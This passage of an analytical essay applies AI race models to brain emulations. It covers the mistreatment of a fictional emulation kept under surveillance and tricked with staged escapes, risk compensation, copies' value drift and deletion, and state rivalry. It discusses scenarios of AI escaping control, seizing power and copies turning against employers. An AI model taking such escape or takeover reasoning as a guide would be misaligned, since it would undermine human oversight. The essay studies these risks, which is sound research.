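Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs. OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes, knowing what the process will involve. It deletes many copies, uses stress and fear to discourage unwanted thoughts, and removes beliefs that conflict with its plans. It keeps Emma confined and under constant surveillance, and often tricks Emma into believing an escape has succeeded, to see what Emma does next. It also limits Emma's abilities, does not pay Emma fairly, and gives Emma no say in the rules that apply to emulations.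 Bradley and Saad add that a mind so unlike ours might suffer in ways no human could imagine, and that the company would have to rule this out too.

In the story, OpenMind uses about 10 million years of Emma's experience to adjust Emma's goals, and then about 10 billion years to test groups of copies. Bradley and Saad do not offer this as a forecast, and it would take far cheaper computing than the 2026 essay expects for early emulations. But they argue that the moral problem remains even for someone who doubts that software can be conscious. They consider it unreasonable, on present evidence, to assign less than a 1% chance to Emma's interests mattering as much as an ordinary human's. At a 1% chance, 10 billion years of testing has the same expected moral weight as 100 million years of testing on a being whose interests certainly matter that much.

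A faithful copy of one volunteer would avoid some of this. It would not need millions of years of training to become coherent, and the volunteer could agree to the tests before the scan, whereas nobody can ask Emma's permission before Emma exists. The agreement would still be imperfect, because some tests only work if the copy doesn't know about them, and a copy that has changed might no longer accept what the volunteer agreed to.

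These wrongs are hard to represent in a race model, because most of them come from precautions. A project could do everything OpenMind does, release an obedient emulation, and still receive the full payoff of 1 for a safe success. More testing could raise both the safety level s and the amount of mistreatment. Skipping the tests would be no kinder, since the team might produce many damaged copies and hand them over to customers sooner.

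Bradley and Saad consider the excuse that a more scrupulous company would simply lose to a less scrupulous one, leaving emulations worse off. They reply that companies that reason this way help create the competition they use as an excuse, since the pressure would ease if every company rejected the argument. They also think that the leading company has a special responsibility not to feed a dangerous race, although they concede that the ethics of technology races are difficult. In the race model, treating emulations well is one more thing that slows a team down. A disaster lowers the team's own payoff, but mistreating emulations does not unless the team cares about them.

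## If failure is milder, do racers take more risk?

If a failed emulation would do less damage than a failed AI, teams would have less reason to take precautions, so failures would happen more often. It takes some algebra to find out whether the smaller harm per failure outweighs the increase in failures.

### Adding severity to the basic model

Armstrong and colleagues (2013) fix the payoff of every disaster at 0. This section extends their model by changing that payoff to 1 − k, where k is the severity of failure, and keeps their other assumptions.

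In the version where no team knows how capable any team is, the benefit of cutting safety by a tiny amount ε is still ε × se/μ, because a failure is equally bad for a team whoever causes it.

The cost of the cut is what changes. A failure used to cost the team 1 and now costs it k, so the cost of the cut falls from ε/n to εk/n. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, which gives:

s = μk/(en)

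As before, s cannot go above 1. At k = 1 this is the original formula, and the safety level falls as k falls.

Rescaling the payoffs gives the same result. Subtracting 1 − k from every payoff and then dividing by k leaves every team's decisions unchanged. A failure is then worth 0 and a safe win 1, as in the original model, while a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e/k. The new race is therefore equivalent to the original race with an enmity of e/k. Halving the severity of failure affects the teams' behaviour exactly as doubling their enmity would, because it makes losing to a rival matter more compared with failing.

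### When milder failures do more harm

The expected loss from a race is the severity of a failure multiplied by its probability. The table gives the probability of failure and the expected loss for three races with μ = 0.8.

| Severity (k) | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20%, loss 0.20 | 68%, loss 0.68 | 84%, loss 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 60%, loss 0.30 | 84%, loss 0.42 | 92%, loss 0.46 |
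| 0.25 | 80%, loss 0.20 | 92%, loss 0.23 | 96%, loss 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 92%, loss 0.092 | 97%, loss 0.097 | 98%, loss 0.098 |

In the two-team race, halving the severity of failure triples the risk, so the expected loss rises by half. The loss doesn't return to its original level until failures are a quarter as severe as they were at the start. In the five-team races, the teams are already so careless that the risk can rise only a little, so halving the severity removes nearly half of the expected loss.

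The expected loss, k(1 − μk/(en)), is greatest when s = 0.5, which means a 50% chance of failure. If the risk is already above 50%, any reduction in severity lowers the expected loss, but below 50% a small reduction raises it and only a large one lowers it. Milder failure can also create risk where there was none. Two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 1.25 take every precaution at k = 1, but at k = 0.5 they have a 37.5% chance of failure and an expected loss of 0.19.

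Some of these figures lie outside the range that Armstrong and colleagues studied. When k is below e, which corresponds to an enmity above 1 in the original model, a team would rather its own project fail than a rival succeed safely. The two-team race leaves the studied range when k falls below 0.5. Within the range, milder failure never helps in that race, because every severity from 0.5 to just below 1 gives a larger expected loss than the original 0.20. The third race leaves the range as soon as k falls below 1. However, the second race improves from 0.68 to 0.42 within the range, so the benefit to reckless races doesn't depend on extreme hostility.

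For a mild accident, the excluded preference isn't even strange. A government might well prefer a wrecked laboratory to a rival's permanent supremacy.

The effect of milder failure also depends on what the teams know. In the two-team race with e = 0.5, halving the severity has the same effect as raising enmity to 1, which gives a 73% chance of failure whether teams know only their own capability or both teams'. The expected loss still falls, from 0.64 to 0.37 with private information and from 0.49 to 0.37 with public information. Milder failure therefore raises the expected loss only when these two teams know neither team's capability, which is also when they are most careful before the severity is halved.

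These figures assume that k is the same however careless a team is, but a hurried emulation project's failures would probably be worse. Suppose that in the two-team race, severity rises steadily from 0.5 for a team that takes every precaution to 1 for a team that takes none. Skipping precautions then makes failure both more likely and more severe. If the teams know this and have no information about capability, they settle on a safety level of about 0.67. The risk of failure is 33% and the expected loss is 0.22, which is much lower than the 0.30 for a fixed severity of 0.5 but slightly higher than in the original race.

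### Would two states pause?

A more recent model of two rival states gives a similar result. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when it would be in a state's own interest to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. Each state either races, with a safety level of 0.85, or pauses, with a safety level of 1. Roussel and colleagues based their estimate of a 15% risk from racing on surveys of AI researchers.

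The winner's advantage, W, corresponds to enmity. The cost of losing control, C, is the harm from an uncontrolled AI, measured on a scale where the benefit of a safe win is 1. A catastrophe therefore has a payoff of −C, which corresponds to k = 1 + C in the extended race model. The original model's disaster corresponds to C = 0, but Roussel and colleagues allow much worse outcomes, such as extinction, with a harm several times as large as the benefit of winning.

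Their other variable, σ, stands for technological uncertainty. When σ is small, a slight lead almost decides the race. For two equally capable states, their formulas make a mutual pause stable if:

1 + C ≥ W(1 − exp(−B))/(2(1 − s)), where B = (1 − s)/σ

The left-hand side is k, and the right-hand side is proportional to W. As in the extended race model, the result depends on how bad failure is compared with losing. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and s = 0.85, a mutual pause is stable only if C is above about 1.6. C must be above about 8.9 for pausing to be the best reply to a racing rival. Between those values, the states can either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

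If an emulation project's failures had a severity below 1, its C would be negative, far below either cutoff. The states could still pause together if losing mattered less to them. A mutual pause is stable if W is at most about 0.39 when k = 1, or 0.19 when k = 0.5.

If one state is ahead, milder failure can end a pause one state at a time. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike. By the same formulas, both states pause at C = 4. At C = 3 the leader still pauses, but the laggard races because it has a chance to overtake. At C = 1 both race. Greater uncertainty favors pausing because it makes a sprint less likely to settle the outcome. For equal states, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two cutoffs from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

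The model gives states very coarse choices. A state that races always takes a 15% risk, so milder failure can make a state race instead of pausing, but cannot make it race more carelessly. A state that pauses can still win, so pausing is more like very careful development than a halt. These simplifications affect the exact cutoffs more than the general result that states hold back only if they fear failure enough.

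Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the cost they perceive, and they argue that the perceived cost of uncontrolled AI has risen since 2023. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments set up. Emulation's reputation for milder accidents would lower that perceived cost, even if undeserved.

### When everyone shares the disaster

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a very different conclusion. In its model, first posted in December 2025, two players are already racing towards artificial general intelligence. Each decides when to deploy it, and waiting longer makes it more likely to be safe. Whoever deploys first takes most or all of the prize, but both suffer equally from a catastrophe.

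Tan compares a player's payoff from deploying with its payoff from letting the rival deploy. The expected loss from a catastrophe appears in both, so it cancels out. Suppose the winner takes everything, deployment costs 10, and the technology has an 80% chance of being safe. A player will deploy rather than let the rival do so if the prize is worth more than 10/0.8, or 12.5. That threshold is the same whether each player would lose 1 or 1,000 in a catastrophe.

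If each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe, deploying has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 37.5. Between 12.5 and 37.5, a player deploys despite expecting a loss, because it expects to do worse by letting the rival go first. Tan calls this range the suicide region. Halving the loss from a catastrophe lowers the region's upper limit to 25 but leaves the lower limit at 12.5. Milder failure is therefore a pure gain in this model, because players deploy at the same prize value as before and lose less in a catastrophe.

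Tan's conclusion differs from that of the extended race model because the two make different assumptions about what a player can change by holding back. In the older model, a more careful team reduces the danger whenever it wins, so severity affects its choice. In Tan's comparison, a player that holds back only lets an equally dangerous rival deploy at the same moment. If waiting led the rival to wait too, both would gain from the extra safety research, and the severity of a catastrophe would matter again. Tan accepts that a severe enough catastrophe can keep players from starting to race, but argues that it cannot stop a race already under way.

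Tan also considers players who each believe that their own technology is safer. Suppose a player thinks its own chance of success is 80% and its rival's is 60%. It then has an extra reason to go first, which is to prevent the rival's more likely catastrophe. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 50, the player would deploy however small the prize was. If the loss were only 25, the player would wait until the prize was worth 6.25. Milder failure slows the race here because preventing the rival's catastrophe becomes a weaker reason to go first.

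Losses that fall only on the player who deploys do not cancel out. In the first example, a penalty of 50 for causing a catastrophe would raise the point of deployment from 12.5 to 25. Tan proposes requiring developers to post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification.

This suggests that the location of the damage could matter as much as the amount. If a disturbed copy wrecked the laboratory that made it and harmed nobody else, the project would have a strong private reason to be careful. It might also lose the race, because its rivals could carry on. In the extended race model, any failure ends the race for everyone, so the model probably exaggerates the temptation to risk small accidents. Roussel and colleagues say their own model needs several extensions, including a race that continues after the first system appears. But if the copy escaped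 and did most of its damage abroad, its makers would have less reason to be careful than they do in Tan's model.

### Evidence from drivers

Risk compensation means taking more risk because accidents have become less harmful. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous with a 1975 study of American car safety rules, *Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without the legally required safety devices. Peltzman concluded that changes in drivers' behaviour had offset virtually all of this benefit. He found evidence of fewer deaths among car occupants, but more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

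Seat belts do little to prevent a crash but make it less harmful to the driver, so they lower k for the driver. Peltzman (1975) suggests in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* that when regulation makes accidents less harmful to drivers, they respond by taking offsetting risks. Pedestrians then faced more crashes, which were no milder for them. An emulation team would likewise choose its risks according to how severe failure would be for itself, while outsiders might face the extra failures at full severity.

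Researchers have disputed the size of the effect ever since. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits of the devices appeared to be much larger. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that wearing belts reduced overall traffic deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated, and found no significant support for risk compensation. Anderson, Liang and Sabia, in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended that analysis with data up to 2019 and associated the stricter kind of belt law with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants.

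On the other side, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers offset the safety benefit by driving less carefully. Peltzman has since called his own study "a primitive piece of work". In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says his critics accept the basic theory of an offsetting response but disagree about how large it is in particular cases.

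Motor racing is a closer comparison because the drivers are trying to beat each other. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, because its records measure accidents more accurately than ordinary traffic data. According to Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), Sobel concluded that safer cars led to more reckless driving and more accidents, but that total injuries still fell. In a later study of a device that protects drivers' necks, cited in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, Pope and Tollison found that serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared while accidents per race increased.

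In NASCAR, drivers took more risks when accidents became milder, but total harm still fell, as in the reckless five-team races in the table. That is encouraging for emulation, although drivers risk their own lives and know fairly well how dangerous a crash is. A government or company that releases a copied mind would have much less experience for judging the danger.

### How much restraint there is to lose

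Economists and political scientists have studied the closely related problem of what happens in a technology race when safety research makes a powerful system less likely to fail. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, let users explore a model in which companies choose between a safer system and a more capable one. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that a safety breakthrough makes any given system safer but also encourages companies to build a riskier one. Competition can erode the whole benefit.

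The exception is a company that has already pushed performance about as far as is practical. It cannot respond to better safety by taking more risk, so every safety improvement reduces the danger. Modeling Cooperation therefore suggests that safety research may be most useful when companies don't care much about safety. The group finds that total risk could rise in the model, but considers this highly unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions.

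The basic race model gives a less hopeful result when extended in the same way to the case where emulation makes failure rarer instead of milder. A team with no precautions then fails with probability q instead of always failing. As long as the teams still have precautions to cut, the chance of failure in equilibrium is 1 − qμ/(en). In the two-team race with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.8, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 raises the chance of failure from 20% to 36%. Lowering k to 0.8 instead has the same effect on risk, but each failure then does less damage. Lowering q reduces the risk only after the teams run out of precautions, which happens when q is about 0.56. The chance of failure returns to 20% when q reaches 0.2.

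*Safety Not Guaranteed* shows how this can happen in a race that lasts several rounds. States in the model can use the most powerful version of a technology they know how to build, or a weaker version they understand better. In an example with a fairly low enmity of 0.3, they always use the most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium where the laggard uses nothing until it catches up. Above 20%, there is an equilibrium where the leader also holds back, and the states use only a weaker version once they are level. Making the most powerful version a little safer can therefore increase the chance that the race ends in disaster. When enmity is higher, states are more willing to use the dangerous version, so safety improvements are more likely to help.

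This resembles the result for severity, but the mechanism isn't identical. The paper defines risk compensation as a response to a lower probability of harm from a given action. It distinguishes this from moral hazard, which arises when a decision-maker can shift harm onto others. An emulation project could be prone to both if its failures were milder and mostly hurt other people.

A developer might take more risk when failure is milder even without a rival. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, models a single laboratory choosing how capable a system to deploy. In the simplest version, the laboratory chooses a capability of S − g, where S is the amount of safety work and g is how much better life without AI would be than the catastrophe. The chance of survival falls as capability rises relative to S. With S = 10 and g = 5, the chance is about 61%. If the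 catastrophe becomes milder, so that g falls to 2, the laboratory deploys a more capable system and the chance of survival falls to 45%. Doubling the safety work while g stays at 5 also lowers the chance of survival, to 47%.

These figures depend on the assumption that more capability is always worth having. If its benefits have a limit, the laboratory eventually has no reason to take more risk, and additional safety work reduces risk as usual. The essay gives aeroplanes as an example. Nobody would have flown much if aeroplanes had remained as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, so making them safer must at first have led to more crashes. But once people were flying widely, airlines had little to gain from recklessness, and further improvements made each flight much safer.

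A commenter on the essay replies that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", and doubts that AI developers are holding back much. If they are already going as fast as they can, safety work cannot make them go faster. The same could be true of emulation. A project that is willing to risk everything at k = 1 cannot become much more reckless at k = 0.5.

### Teams that misjudge the danger

Teams choose how much risk to take based on how severe they expect a failure to be. If they are wrong, the expected loss in the no-information model is the true severity, k, multiplied by the risk they chose using their mistaken estimate of k.

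Suppose the true severity of failure in the two-team race is 0.5, but both teams still believe it is 1. They keep the risk at 20%, so the expected loss is 0.10, half that of the original race. If they learn the truth, the risk rises to 60% and the expected loss to 0.30. If they believe the severity is 0.5 when it is actually 1, the risk is also 60%, but the expected loss is 0.60. Emulation does the most good when its builders overestimate the danger, and the most harm when they believe an overly optimistic account of human motives.

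*Notes on risk compensation* cautions that not every mistake about safety has this effect. If the laboratory it describes always believes that twice as much safety work has been done as really has, it takes more risk overall, but extra safety work still backfires under the same conditions. The strength of the laboratory's response changes when it misjudges how much difference each improvement makes. The essay therefore recommends improvements that developers are likely to underrate.

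Teams might also fail to respond to severity even if they judged it correctly. A laboratory's testing may depend on the law, on staff who would resign over a skipped check, or on habits from earlier projects, and these may not change when accidents become less severe. If severity halves, expected harm falls as long as the risk less than doubles. In the two-team race, that means the risk must stay below 40%, so the race becomes less harmful if the teams make less than half of the adjustment the model predicts. Most of the seat-belt studies suggest a weak response, but most drivers, unlike these teams, are not competing with each other.

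## Do copies stay loyal and stable?

Race models treat each team as one player with one set of aims. Once emulations exist, a team might consist of a million copies of one person, all starting with the same memories and loyalties. If the copies later change, the human motives that were supposed to make failure milder may disappear. If they change in different directions, one team may split into several, and in the basic race model, more teams usually means less safety.

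### How copies come apart

Experience is the most ordinary cause of value drift, a change in a mind's aims or loyalties. Suppose one copy spends a year guarding a data centre while another designs new emulations. They will make different friends and hear different arguments, and each may feel that it works harder and deserves more. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether institutions could preserve their values for millions of years, notes that humans seem to store their values as a mixture of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. If so, engineers could not simply lock an emulation's values and leave the rest of its mind free to learn, because learning might change the values too.

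Engineers might also change copies on purpose. Shulman expects them to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery and genetic changes in software, hoping to find better workers. Most of these experiments would probably leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might raise its productivity. An edit that makes a copy work longer hours could easily do so by making it care less about something else.

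Selection can change the values of a population even if no individual copy's values change. Suppose 1% of a workforce is a variant that cares about little except work, and the variant's numbers grow 5% more than everyone else's in each round of copying. After about 94 rounds, it makes up half of the workforce. Shulman argues that strong competition could force owners to adopt changes that raise productivity even if those changes also raise the risk of insanity or altered values. An owner who refused would lose business to one who accepted, much as a careful laboratory loses to a careless one in the race model.

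### Deleting copies before they change

In Shulman's account, copies could stay loyal if they accepted deletion before they had time to drift. He uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the group's shared aims.

Shulman's argument begins with productivity. People work much better when they are less tired, distracted or bored. An emulation's owner could save its state regularly and pick out the moment when it worked best. For each short task, the owner would start a new copy from that moment, let it work for perhaps an hour and then delete it. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold. For a longer job, a copy would first learn the background, and the owner would then save a new state to copy from.

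Saved states would also let a group improve its workers by experiment. It could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Shulman considers this the larger benefit, because the improvements accumulate.

The same procedure could produce loyal workers. All copies of a saved state start with the same motives, so what testers learn about some of them applies to the others. Testers could put copies through exhaustive psychological examinations and staged situations while observing the software directly. The group would then put copies of the approved state to work and replace each one after a limited time, before experience could change it. Shulman concludes that a group could run any number of copies with identical, stable motives, and that these copies could cooperate even without laws to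 enforce cooperation.

All of this requires copies that consent to deletion, since copies that care mainly about themselves would rather escape. Shulman gives some reasons to think suitable people exist. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might think that being deleted and replaced by last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Shulman acknowledges that the survey did not ask about copies that live side by side. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death, knowing that the remaining copies would carry on with their commitments. Even someone who cares only about their own future has a reason to encourage this attitude, because if they care equally about two future copies, they will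 want those copies to care about each other.

Shulman then argues that the market would favour such groups. As long as a skilled emulation could earn more than it cost to rent a computer, owners would make more copies. Wages would fall and computing prices would rise until a typical emulation earned just enough to keep running. At that point, even a modestly more productive group could outbid the others for computers, and emulations that insisted on surviving could no longer afford to keep running. A superorganism could also profit more easily from its improvements. Unlimited copying of a better worker would quickly drive its wages down to subsistence, but members with shared aims could limit their own numbers without relying on copyright law.

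The weak point in this argument is the template, the saved state from which copies are made. Deleting copies stops them from drifting away from it, but a group that competes by training and editing must keep replacing it. After a hundred generations of selection for productivity, every copy might be perfectly loyal to a template that has little in common with the original person. The group could test each new template's loyalties, but the testers would probably come from the previous generation, so small changes could still add up. Freezing the template would avoid this problem, but the group would then fall behind its competitors.

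### A constitution or a tyranny

A workforce with identical, stable motives could serve almost any ruler. Shulman imagines billions of copies staffing an army, a civil service and a police force, perhaps with one copy assigned to watch each of the other residents. They could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or a liberal democratic constitution, but they could also maintain "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He concludes that superorganisms make it easier for a single power to control the world. This raises the risk that a power with terrible values takes control, but lowers the risk that unrestrained competition destroys everything people care about.

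Such a tyranny could have both an ageless ruler and supporters who never defect, and the supporters may matter more for keeping it in power. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. It also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An ageless ruler might therefore do more to preserve a regime's doctrine than to keep the regime in power.

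Resetting would remove another common limit on tyranny. A human guard who carries out cruel orders may begin to doubt them after a week, but a guard reset to the same saved state every morning would never have time to develop those doubts. The guard would have all the compassion that the original person had when the state was saved, but the regime could choose a person, and a moment in that person's life, for whom compassion would not prevent obedience.

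A liberal government could use the same methods without freezing its opinions. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution might resist every source of change except a few it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For an important decision, it could start several reset copies of a mind it trusted, describe the situation differently to each, and let them argue. The technology does not favour this over the totalitarian version. The outcome depends on who controls the saved states and whether anyone else can inspect them.

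### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written at length about a future economy of emulations, answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He separates two arguments in Shulman's paper. The general argument is that coordination brings large gains and shared values make it easier, so evolution should favour superorganisms. The other is that emulations make shared values unusually easy to achieve.

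Against the general argument, Hanson points out that smaller units have historically had more unified values. An organism's brain is more unified than its family or species, and a team or firm more than a nation. Winning groups have often enforced loyalty on a small scale, but with much less success on large scales. Coordination also doesn't require shared values, and even perfectly shared values don't guarantee it. It isn't obvious, either, that values in a large mind can be separated from the rest of it. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may diverge, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. Even if sharing values were a net benefit, Hanson argues, this would imply only somewhat larger groups than today's and give no reason to expect a single worldwide one.

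In reply to the argument about emulations, Hanson first argues that a group that allows only brief copies of one central mind will innovate less, because it loses what its members would have learned by specialising. Copies that have adapted to different jobs may be hard to merge into one mind that can do them all, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also doubts that loyalty testing has no drawbacks. Evolution and culture have long shaped humans to be loyal members of teams, so making minds even more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

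Hanson then argues that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more cheaply. Individual farmers have long lived with the risk of starving if their land did not produce enough, without needing to belong to a superorganism. An emulation could even agree before its creation that it would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for it. Emulations would need property rights anyway to prevent other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and applying those rights within a group of copies would add little cost.

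In a note added to the post, he accepts that all the workers in some range of tasks may be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that these copies will find it a little easier to coordinate. But he sees no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales. A later post, *Cooperate or Specialize*, predicts that employers would resist unity among copies. Industrial economies had to suppress strong family clans, which encouraged nepotism and discouraged people from moving to new cities and jobs. Firms and cities of emulations would have the same reasons to be wary of clans of copies and to avoid depending too heavily on any one clan.

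In the online discussion of Hanson's first post, a reader doubted the paper's premises. Shulman replied that he did not assume emulation would come before other kinds of machine intelligence, and thought it probably would not. The paper was about what would follow if it did. The reader also thought that advanced beings would trade rather than compete as hard as they could. Shulman pointed to Hanson's own work on space colonisation, in which competing colonists spend almost everything they have on expanding faster. The reader also suggested that a monopolies commission might break up any superorganism that grew too large. Shulman replied that a commission strong enough to overcome every challenger would itself be a single world power.

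These replies leave most of Hanson's objections about cost unanswered, but Shulman's original paper partially answers the one about contracts. Somebody has to enforce a contract against a copy that has changed its mind about dying, and Shulman suggests that regulating emulations might require emulated police, perhaps organised as superorganisms to keep their own values stable. Hanson's strongest objections, about lost innovation and specialisation, also matter least for police and soldiers, whose work is fairly uniform. So Hanson may well be right that a market of emulations would not merge into a single superorganism, and Shulman right about the police force, which matters more for the risk of tyranny.

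### One team or many

Copies matter only in a later race between teams that already have them, for example to build a faster or more intelligent version.

A clan of copies counts as one team in the race model if its members work on a single project and do not care which of them succeeds. In the version by Armstrong and colleagues where nobody knows how capable any team is, the safety level is μ/(en). If teams resent some rivals more than others, but every team has the same average enmity towards its rivals, the same reasoning works with that average in place of e.

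Suppose two united clans race with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.8, so that the chance of failure is 20%. If each clan splits into two factions that resent each other as much as they resent outsiders, four teams are racing and the chance of failure rises to 60%. If the factions in each clan don't mind which of them wins, it still rises to 40%. With four attempts instead of two, the clans' best attempts tend to finish closer together, so a small cut in safety is more likely to decide which clan wins. A clan that shares aims but runs two projects is therefore not equivalent to one team.

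Splitting also lowers the clans' expected payoffs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same race model to study a profit-sharing pledge by AI firms. It gives a team's expected payoff as the chance of safety multiplied by 1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n. This comes to 0.6 for each united clan and 0.25 for each of the four hostile factions. A clan's leaders would therefore have a reason to reset its members even if resetting did not raise productivity.

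Factions of the same clan could be especially dangerous rivals when everyone's capability is public, because they would be almost equally capable. Mild enmity between closely matched teams can reduce safety more than strong enmity between teams that are further apart. In the earlier example, a leader with a margin of 0.2 over a rival with an enmity of 0.5 chose a safety level of 0.4. If that leader is a clan that splits into two factions only 0.02 apart in capability, the safety level falls to 0.2, even if the weaker faction's enmity is just 0.1.

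A clan can more easily remain one team if tasks are short, the copies accept deletion, and one trusted group controls the saved state and the computers. Long tasks, specialised jobs and a strong wish to survive divide the copies. Anyone who steals a saved state can also set up a rival team with nearly the same skills.

These conditions suggest that researchers would be harder to keep united than guards. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes frequent resets for minds whose tasks need little background knowledge. A mind that needs to learn for a long time would keep its memories, while others with less knowledge of the task supervised and tested it. Developing a new technology mostly requires such long learning. Researchers could instead pass notes to their next copies, but if each copy worked for 40 hours and left notes that took an hour to read, the twenty-first copy would spend half its working life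 reading. Shorter notes would lose knowledge. Saving a researcher's new state for later copies would keep the knowledge, but also any change in values. A clan in a race would be under pressure to let its best researchers run for longer between resets.

Copies might also change sides together. An argument that turns one copy against its employer should have much the same effect on every copy that hears it right after starting from the same saved state. The clan would still be one team, but its aims would have changed. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that majority votes among many minds with slightly different backgrounds could cancel out random drift. Voting would not help if the minds all drifted the same way.

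If employers mix clans, as Hanson expects, two rival laboratories might both employ copies of the same engineer, who might care little which laboratory won. If the copies made the decisions, their indifference would reduce enmity between the laboratories. Otherwise, it would worry the owners, who might respond by choosing or editing copies for loyalty to the laboratory. That would restore the enmity and make the copies less like the person they came from.

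### Whose motives survive

Value drift weakens the main reason for expecting failures to be mild. A copy may start with the original person's affection for other people and lose it over years of isolation, or its successors may lose it through selection for work. Shulman warns that the eventual population might seem utterly without value to earlier generations of humans and emulations. A failure soon after the first scan might therefore have a lower severity, k, than one after many rounds of editing. Shulman recommends carefully shaping the first emulations through selection, testing and cultivation, so that any later superorganisms share more of humanity's values.

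Resetting a copy to a saved state protects against gradual drift, but it preserves whatever motives somebody decided to save. A volunteer might have been kind to friends and obedient at work, and a project director could value only the obedience. The volunteer's attachments would also go out of date. A copy restored from a state saved ten years earlier would expect to see a child who was now an adult, and would have to rely on its employer for news of the intervening years. Whoever wrote that briefing would strongly influence how the copy applied its unchanged values.

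In the earlier illustration, out of 100 failures, 10 caused extinction, 30 led to lasting tyranny and 60 were recoverable accidents. Suppose that resetting prevents half of the extinctions and many of the accidents but makes tyranny easier to maintain, so that 5 failures cause extinction, 60 lead to lasting tyranny and 35 are recoverable accidents. If tyranny counts as 0.3, the average severity rises slightly, from 0.22 to 0.25. If tyranny counts as 0.9, it rises from 0.40 to 0.61. These figures leave out the possibility that resetting also makes failures rarer.

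## Does conflict between states restore the danger?

In the race models, a project succeeds if its product does what its makers intended. A state with a clan of loyal, stable copies of a patriotic officer would have succeeded in this sense, but its rivals might see the copies as a threat, because faithful copies would serve the officer's country and regard the same countries as enemies. Human motives could therefore make failure milder without reducing the fear of losing that drives the race.

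### Loyal to whom?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. A defence ministry choosing whom to scan would likewise probably look for someone too decent to turn on the ministry but willing to plan an attack on an enemy, and such people are not rare.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five ways that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. An AI with the wrong aims might seize power, or a small group might use an obedient AI to dominate everyone else. States might go to war to stop each other from getting the technology. A series of disruptions might wear society down until it collapsed, or people might gradually hand over control to AI without anyone intending it. Making AI do what its designers want removes only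 the first danger, and human motives in an emulation would remove roughly the same one. A copied person might also refuse a monstrous order, but a rival state could hardly rely on that if the person was chosen for obedience.

The race model represents a state's fear of losing as enmity, e. In the earlier example, where μ = 0.8 and the severity of failure, k, is 0.5, two states with an enmity of 0.5 had an expected loss of 0.30. Under the severity formula, s = μk/(en), reducing enmity to 0.25 lowers the chance of failure to 20% and the expected loss to 0.10, while increasing it to 0.8 raises the chance of failure to 75% and the expected loss to about 0.38.

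In the original race, the same two states had an expected loss of 0.20, with k = 1 and enmity e = 0.5. Emulation that halves the severity of failure reduces this loss only if enmity also falls below about 0.33. The argument for emulation therefore holds only if human motives make losing less frightening as well as failure milder.

A losing state could at least understand what the winner's copies wanted. If it could examine a saved copy, it might be able to check whether the winner's promises were sincere. But copies could also occupy a conquered country without conscripts or mutinies, so losing to them might be worse than losing to an ordinary army. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a common assumption in international relations that states care above all about survival. On that assumption, being at an adversary's mercy is as bad as anything that can happen, including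 human extinction. Enmity is then 1, which gives an 80% chance of failure when k = 0.5.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with an American government that is about to develop superintelligence. It puts the risk of losing control at 10%, and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. Since it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it goes ahead. If losing control of an emulation were only half as bad, and Chinese dominance were as bad as before, America would have reason to go ahead if the chance of a successful Chinese project were above 5%, instead of 10%.

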